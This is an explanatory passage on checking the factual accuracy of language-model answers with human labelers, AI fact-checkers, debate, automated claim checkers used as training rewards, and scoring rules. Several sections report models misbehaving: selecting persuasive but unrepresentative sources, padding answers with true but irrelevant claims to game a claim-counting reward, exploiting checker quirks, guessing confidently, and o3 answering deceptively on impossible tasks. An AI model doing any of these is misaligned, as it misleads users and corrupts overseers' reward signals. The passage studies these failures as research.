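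Even with the sources provided, labelers took about ten minutes per comparison. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, almost the same rate as InstructGPT's labelers, but the tasks differ too much for this to show whether the references helped. Labelers could also mark how well the sources supported each claim, but the reward model was trained only on their final choice. When Nakano and colleagues tried adding some of the extra information to its training, its accuracy didn't improve significantly. Schulman called this kind of result frustrating, because a comparison might take half an hour and yield one bit of information. The result also weakens the case for claim-level labels, at least with the models of 2021.

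GopherCite, a DeepMind model described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), made checking even easier. It supported each answer with a single quotation, and the software allowed it to quote only text that appeared on the page. Labelers judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On short factual questions, 80% of answers passed both tests, compared with 67% on questions that needed an explanation. When the model declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which its answers had the lowest reward scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

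### A real quotation can support a false claim

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Labelers found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. But when labelers compared the same answers with the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22.4% as truthful. So more than a third of the answers were untrue even though labelers had accepted their supporting quotations.

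For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The labelers' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of these verdicts. A harder problem is that few sources state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so when a model has to quote a source, the false answer may be easier to support than the true one.

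A model can also pick sources that suit its claim. Suppose 5% of the web pages on a subject contain a passage that seems to support a false claim. A model that reads 60 pages has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The labeler can confirm that the passage supports the claim without learning about the other pages. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation, because it received the quotation but not the rest of the document.

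Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewarded models for choosing references that labelers would find convincing, whether or not those references reflected the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They also worried that citations made its answers look more authoritative than they were.

Still, 75% of WebGPT's answers on TruthfulQA were true, and it did better than GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues credit its tendency to use reliable sources, which came partly from the search engine's filtering and partly from their instructions. GopherCite had no explicit protection against untrustworthy pages. The two projects differed in many other ways, but it makes sense to ask labelers to judge the source as well as the quotation.

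### Sending an AI fact-checker's doubtful cases to people

A separate fact-checker has no answer of its own to defend, and it can look for evidence against a claim as well as for it. Leike (2023) gave the basic argument for this kind of help in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: if a model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it. CriticGPT later applied the idea to code. Leike also described the main difficulty, knowing when to trust an assistant on a task that people can't judge themselves.

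Jain and colleagues tested such an assistant on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of attempts that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

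They also had 475 people judge the sentences without the assistant. These participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, and could research the claims online.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person, unassisted | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unassisted people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unassisted people judging its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
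| The AI, with people who saw its evidence judging those cases | 91.3% |

The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the unassisted majority vote instead of 80.6%, but either figure is below the AI's.

The low-confidence cases were the 280 sentences on which at most 62% of the AI's attempts agreed. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. People therefore got about 30 more sentences right than the AI, which raised accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 percentage points.

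This arrangement works only if the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes well. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences it was confident about, which no one reviewed. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they measured the results on, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

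### Why the AI's verdict misled people

Jain and colleagues gave separate groups different parts of the AI's output to find out what people should see when they judge the doubtful cases. The table shows the accuracy of individual people, not majority votes, on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
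| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper shows the last figure only in a chart, but it follows from the other two and the AI's own accuracy.

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. They over-relied on it, accepting wrong verdicts on sentences that they would often have judged correctly alone. The gains and losses nearly canceled out, and the small overall improvement could have been due to chance. Quotations without a verdict helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong.

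One reason is that an AI can find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose it finds a page about pumps that empty a canal chamber for repairs, and concludes that pumps fill the chambers when ships pass through. A labeler who reads the quotation may notice the word "repairs", but a summary followed by the verdict "accurate" gives them less reason to check. Jain and colleagues argue that evidence without a conclusion makes people do their own analysis.

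People relied too much on the AI when its verdict came with a confidence score or with its evidence and reasoning, perhaps because these made the verdict more persuasive. Showing only the verdict didn't clearly cause over-reliance. The problem occurred even though the researchers had warned people that the AI could be wrong and the confidence scores were low on these sentences. A bonus for accuracy didn't reduce it.

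Showing people the AI's verdict is most useful when the AI is usually right. But in this study, the AI alone was more accurate on those sentences than people who had its help. People were needed most on the doubtful cases, where the AI's verdict was least trustworthy.

### Practice helped about as much as evidence

The 91.3% result came from an additional round in which 264 people saw the search results and quotations. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% result came from the first round. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of the difference.

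A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the doubtful sentences, their accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly more than the quotations had raised it for less practiced people. When the practiced people judged the doubtful cases, the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the quotations, so the quotations no longer made a clear difference.

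The AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who tested an assistant on new labelers and kept using it for a year could end up with worse labels than if the labelers had worked alone.

This limits how far the finding about evidence generalizes. Quotations help people who are new to checking facts and carry little risk of over-reliance. People who already know how to search may do just as well by finding the same pages themselves. All forms of assistance also made people slower, so a project could instead spend that time on training or on more labelers per sentence.

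### Where the correct verdicts came from

All these percentages depend on gold labels, which Jain and colleagues got from people trained specifically in fact-checking. Three of them judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. If any of the three thought a sentence didn't need checking, the researchers removed it. The researchers also reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate.

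If the trained checkers were each right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right 97.2% of the time. About 54 of the 1,918 gold labels would then be wrong, which is more than the roughly 38 sentences that separate 89.3% from 91.3%.

Wrong gold labels can lower every method's score about equally, in which case the methods can still be compared. They are more of a problem if one method shares the gold labelers' mistakes. For instance, if a false claim appears on many websites, the trained checkers, the AI and the people who read its quotations may all accept it. The study would then count the AI and its readers as right, and anyone who correctly rejected the claim as wrong.

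The researchers had people judge single sentences because reliable gold labels for whole answers were harder to collect. An assistant that helps labelers judge single sentences more accurately may not help them as much when they choose between long answers.

### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. In the canal task, a debater for answer B could point to the claim about pumps and quote a source that contradicts it.

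In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judged debates between LLMs over the answers to questions about science fiction stories. The LLMs could read the stories but the judges couldn't, and software checked whether the LLMs' quotations were genuine. After three rounds of debate, judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. People with the story in front of them had scored 89% on similar questions.

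Judges who talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, were right 78% of the time. When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate with debaters and less accurate with a single adviser. This matters for RLHF because an ordinary answer is more like the adviser's argument than a debate. It presents one side, and training on human approval can make it more persuasive.

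Earlier experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The arguments did not help judges who hadn't read the text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

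Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, showing people one AI fact-check that called the sentence accurate and another that called it inaccurate. Individual accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% without assistance, but the difference could be due to chance. People didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it when it was right. They may have ignored it, since they had twice as much text to read as with the next longest form of help. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

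Researchers often explain these mixed results by arguing that debate should help most when the debaters have information the judge lacks, as they did in Khan's experiment, and less when judges can search the web themselves. But Parrish's judges also lacked the text, and the arguments still didn't help them. Khan and colleagues added verified quotations, more rounds and judges they had trained and screened, and nobody has shown which of these changes made the difference.

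More recent studies have tested debate on people who start out with false beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Yet when people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of them still had the right answer at the end.

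In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a large improvement that still left them only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser again made no clear difference. When several judges' answers were combined in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

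Debate therefore looks promising where a labeler has a mistaken belief or can't see the evidence, and it seems safer than a single persuasive adviser. But 57.6% accuracy would still be poor for training data. These experiments also gave judges two opposing answers, one of them correct. In ordinary labeling, both answers may contain the same error, and pointing it out would help neither debater.

### What specialists add

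Specialists can judge answers that general labelers can't follow, though the experts who took GPQA and the PhD students who checked research reports still made many mistakes. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for grading models' answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Physicians didn't always agree on whether an answer met a criterion, even though a single criterion is much narrower than a choice between two whole answers. When OpenAI asked physicians to improve models' answers, they raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not of those from April 2025 models. The newer answers may still have had errors, because the criteria cover only problems that physicians thought to include.

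The people who supplied the gold labels for the DeepMind study were trained in fact-checking, but not in every subject that Gemini's users asked about. Fact-checking training may help more than a degree in the subject for claims that anyone can look up, such as how canal locks fill. But if a question about drug interactions depends on a patient's other conditions, a good searcher may find the right page and still misapply it.

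Projects also need a way to select good labelers. Menick and colleagues kept only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of test comparisons. This removes careless labelers, but it can also remove people who noticed something the researchers missed. Testing candidates on answers with known errors would avoid this, as long as the errors resemble the ones models make.

### Labelers who use AI without saying so

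Some labelers already use AI assistants without their employers' knowledge. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% had used a language model. The study was small, and using a model is more tempting when writing a summary than when choosing between two answers. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, about 30% of workers used a language model for summaries when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

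Much less is known about how often people use chatbots to judge facts. A labeler who does so will usually get a verdict with an explanation, the kind of help that caused over-reliance in the DeepMind study. Copying from chatbots also removes some of the benefit of having several labelers. If two of three labelers copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, they always outvote the third, and the majority is exactly as accurate as the chatbot. If the chatbot is also similar to the model that wrote the answer, it may well make the same mistakes, and the developers would record them as independent human agreement.

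## Replacing human verdicts with automated checks

Developers who pay for human judgement get an AI's instead when labelers secretly copy a chatbot's verdicts. Many developers now use AI checkers openly. These checkers can look up every claim in a long answer within seconds and aren't affected by fatigue, so they can score far more answers than people can. They also make mistakes, and training a policy on their scores can teach it to exploit those mistakes.

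### How a program checks an answer

Most of these checkers follow roughly the same steps as a careful labeler. Suppose a checker receives the earlier example, "Since 1914, electric pumps have filled the chambers with fresh water from Gatun Lake."

1. A language model splits the sentence into its four claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone. "Pumps fill the chambers" becomes "Electric pumps fill the lock chambers of the Panama Canal."
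3. The program searches the web, or a fixed collection of texts, for evidence on each claim.
4. A language model reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.
5. The program combines the verdicts. Three of the four claims pass, so the sentence scores 75%.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored an answer by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports. They scored individual claims rather than whole sentences because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Freelancers first checked the claims by hand, at about $4 per answer. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3% when checked against Wikipedia.

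The researchers then automated the process. With the best checker for each of the three models they tested, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. But an average can be accurate even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Tossing a coin for each claim would have given InstructGPT about 50%, only 7.5 points from its human score of 42.5%. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a smaller model, yet often produced less accurate averages, because most of its mistakes were false claims it accepted. Balanced mistakes do little harm when researchers want one score for a whole model, but they matter more in training, where each answer's reward depends on its own verdicts.

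SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, checked claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia alone. It agreed with the FActScore freelancers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 disagreements online themselves and found that SAFE was right in 76 cases and the freelancers in 19. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims and the freelancers on about 23%. Both rates would be higher if SAFE and the freelancers made the same mistake on some claims, since the researchers checked only disagreements. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the freelancers, who had to judge claims by Wikipedia and so would have rejected true claims that it doesn't mention.

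### Turning the checks into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy writes, so a slow checker is impractical. VeriScore, a newer checker of the same kind, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once, then used it to train Llama 3.1 8B. If an answer makes *T* claims and the checker finds support for *F* of them, its reward is:

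*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 36 are supported. The first term is 0.91 for the short answer and 0.88 for the long one, so accuracy alone favors the short answer. But the long answer contains 26 more supported facts, and with λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, adding the second term brings its score to 1.24, compared with 1.15 for the short answer.

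Chen and colleagues trained models with different combinations of these terms and tested them on six sets of prompts. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
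| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The judge gave its lowest ratings to the model with the most accurate and second most detailed answers. That model had learned to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker that scores only claims would rate this evasive answer highly. Adding the relevance term fixed most of the problem, and the resulting model made about half as many unsupported claims per answer as the original (10.8 versus 22.1).

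Models can also raise their accuracy by writing less. Before the reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate whichever of ten drafts had the highest share of supported claims. The share in the model's answers rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

The gains are large, but in biographies more than half of the final model's claims still lacked support. The training reward and the final measurement both came from versions of VeriScore, though run with different language models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks, and because of the cost they did not have people check the results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model making claims that are easier for VeriScore to confirm.

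*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward for accuracy. A long answer gets 1 point if the reference material supports every claim, and 0 otherwise. This strongly favors short answers, because every extra claim is another chance to lose the point. The full reward also includes a penalty based on information density. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with a graded reward and an all-or-nothing one. It likewise describes adding terms for detail and relevance to the graded reward to prevent overly short responses.

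*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses omissions more directly. Its reward combines a checklist of relevant facts with a model that estimates whether the answer's claims are true, so training needs no web searches. The checklist comes from verified facts that the base model could already express, so the reward probably would not penalize an answer for omitting an important fact that the base model could not express.

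Developers can train the checker too. In *Veri-R1* (2025), a checker chooses between "support", "refute" and "not enough info", so a random guess is right a third of the time. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the training also gives points for finding the right evidence.

### AI graders in system cards

AI companies also use AI graders to measure how often their finished models make mistakes, and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's safety and abilities. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. People who independently judged claims extracted by the grader agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. In describing this test, OpenAI doesn't specify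 how many claims people judged or what expertise they had.

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of incorrect claims at 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. Both are much lower than the 25% rate at which the grader and people disagreed. In each disagreement, one of them had called the claim wrong, so between them they rejected at least a quarter of the claims. Either those claims were harder than usual, or people rejected many that the grader accepted. The exact error rates are therefore uncertain, but the comparison between models is fairly safe if the grader treats both alike.

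GPT-5 averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, compared with 7.7 for o3, while the chart's figures imply that incorrect claims fell from about 1.1 per answer for o3 to 0.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5's lower error rate therefore didn't come mainly from making fewer claims.

In a second test, o3 graded the answers. It listed the claims in each answer, then looked them up in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Since o3 was also grading its own answers, it may have marked some of its own false claims as true, in which case the real gap could be larger. But if GPT-5 made the same errors, o3 would have missed those too.

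Later cards rely more on errors that users reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses past conversations in which users flagged a factual mistake, and measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test. These conversations give developers known errors to check for, but only those that users noticed.

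OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, describes another AI grader with web access. On three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. None of these three 2026 documents reports, in its section on hallucinations, how often the grader agrees with people. The 75% figure from 2025 is a weak substitute, since newer models' remaining errors are probably harder to spot. The July card also warns that the AI judge used to detect fabricated facts in simulated conversations has lower precision, so more of the facts it flags as fabricated are not.

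### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

A model can also avoid a false claim by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing, however accurate the grader is.

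Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its criteria suggest that an answer admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair one with made-up details.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty in advance. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects this score from answering:

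*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is −0.6, so the model should decline. Shah and Zhou's payment rule encourages labelers to skip questions for much the same reason.

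OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. The models could not search the web. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 points per wrong answer to OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 | −65 |
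| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 | −84 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

If only right answers count, o4-mini beats GPT-5 thinking mini by two points, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5 thinking mini does best of the four models, but a model that always declined to answer would score 0 and beat them all. OpenAI's test didn't include these penalties, and models that knew about them might have declined more often.

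As with labelers' scores, missed errors make guessing pay more often, so developers would need a larger penalty on questions that graders often misjudge.

Kalai and colleagues make an argument about incentives, but they did not train a model with the new scoring. OpenAI provides some evidence that rewarding honesty works. It gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, such as ones with a broken tool or a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a test with missing images, 9% of GPT-5's answers were deceptive, compared with 87% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole drop. It is also easier to know that an image is missing than that a remembered fact is wrong.

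Models still often guess without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Some questions left out information needed to identify their subject. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers noted the missing context or stated an assumption before answering.

### Proofs that a computer can check

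Some mathematical work avoids these problems because the checker doesn't have to find or weigh evidence. Every step in a formal proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program can confirm that it does. A computer checked all 17 million lines of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A labeler reading one line per second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to get through it, and would be very likely to miss a faulty step somewhere.

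A proof checker rejects a formal proof if a single step fails, and nobody has to be persuaded by the argument or even understand it. Length therefore matters much less for formal proofs than for prose, where the chance of an undetected error grows with every claim. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement and the definitions it uses are usually far shorter than the proof.

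No comparable set of rules can establish how the Panama Canal's locks fill. A program could derive the answer from a formal description of the canal, but someone would first have to check that the description was true.

### What automated checks still need from people

Checkers for prose need correct human verdicts for training and testing. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a checker on answers to everyday questions from Tencent's search engine. One group of annotators marked whether each sentence matched the documents supplied with it. Other annotators then researched whether each sentence was true and explained their verdicts.

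For example, a model asked when George Orwell wrote *1984* may find a document that correctly gives 1949 as the publication date and reply that he wrote it that year, when he actually wrote it in 1948. A checker that only compares the answer with the document could easily miss the difference between writing and publishing.

About 87% of the data was labeled correct, so a checker that approved everything would be right about 87% of the time and catch no errors. Ma and colleagues therefore measured how well their checker identified incorrect sentences, using the F1 score, which combines the share of incorrect sentences caught with the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect. Their best version scored 0.34 out of 1, which is what a checker would score if both shares were 34%. Using the checker as part of a reward still improved the correctness of a policy's answers by up to 30.3%, which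 suggests that a weak signal can help if its mistakes don't consistently favor wrong answers.

People also choose which sources an automated checker should trust. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page claiming that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for new directors, while a table on Wikipedia listed only one. A checker that retrieves the wrong passage can confirm the false claim. Searching the whole web gives the checker more evidence but also more unreliable pages, and someone has to decide how it should handle sources that conflict.

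Finally, the share of claims that are supported doesn't show whether an answer is misleading. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the assumption that every claim matters equally. Under that assumption, a 40-claim answer about a heart drug scores 97.5% whether its one mistake is the year of approval or the dose. An answer with no mistakes scores 100% even if it leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug. Min and colleagues give a milder example, in which a largely accurate biography of Mary I of England describes her removal from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she returned to it and became queen. Developers can check answers against a list of essential facts, but a doctor would have to decide that the drug interaction belongs on the list.
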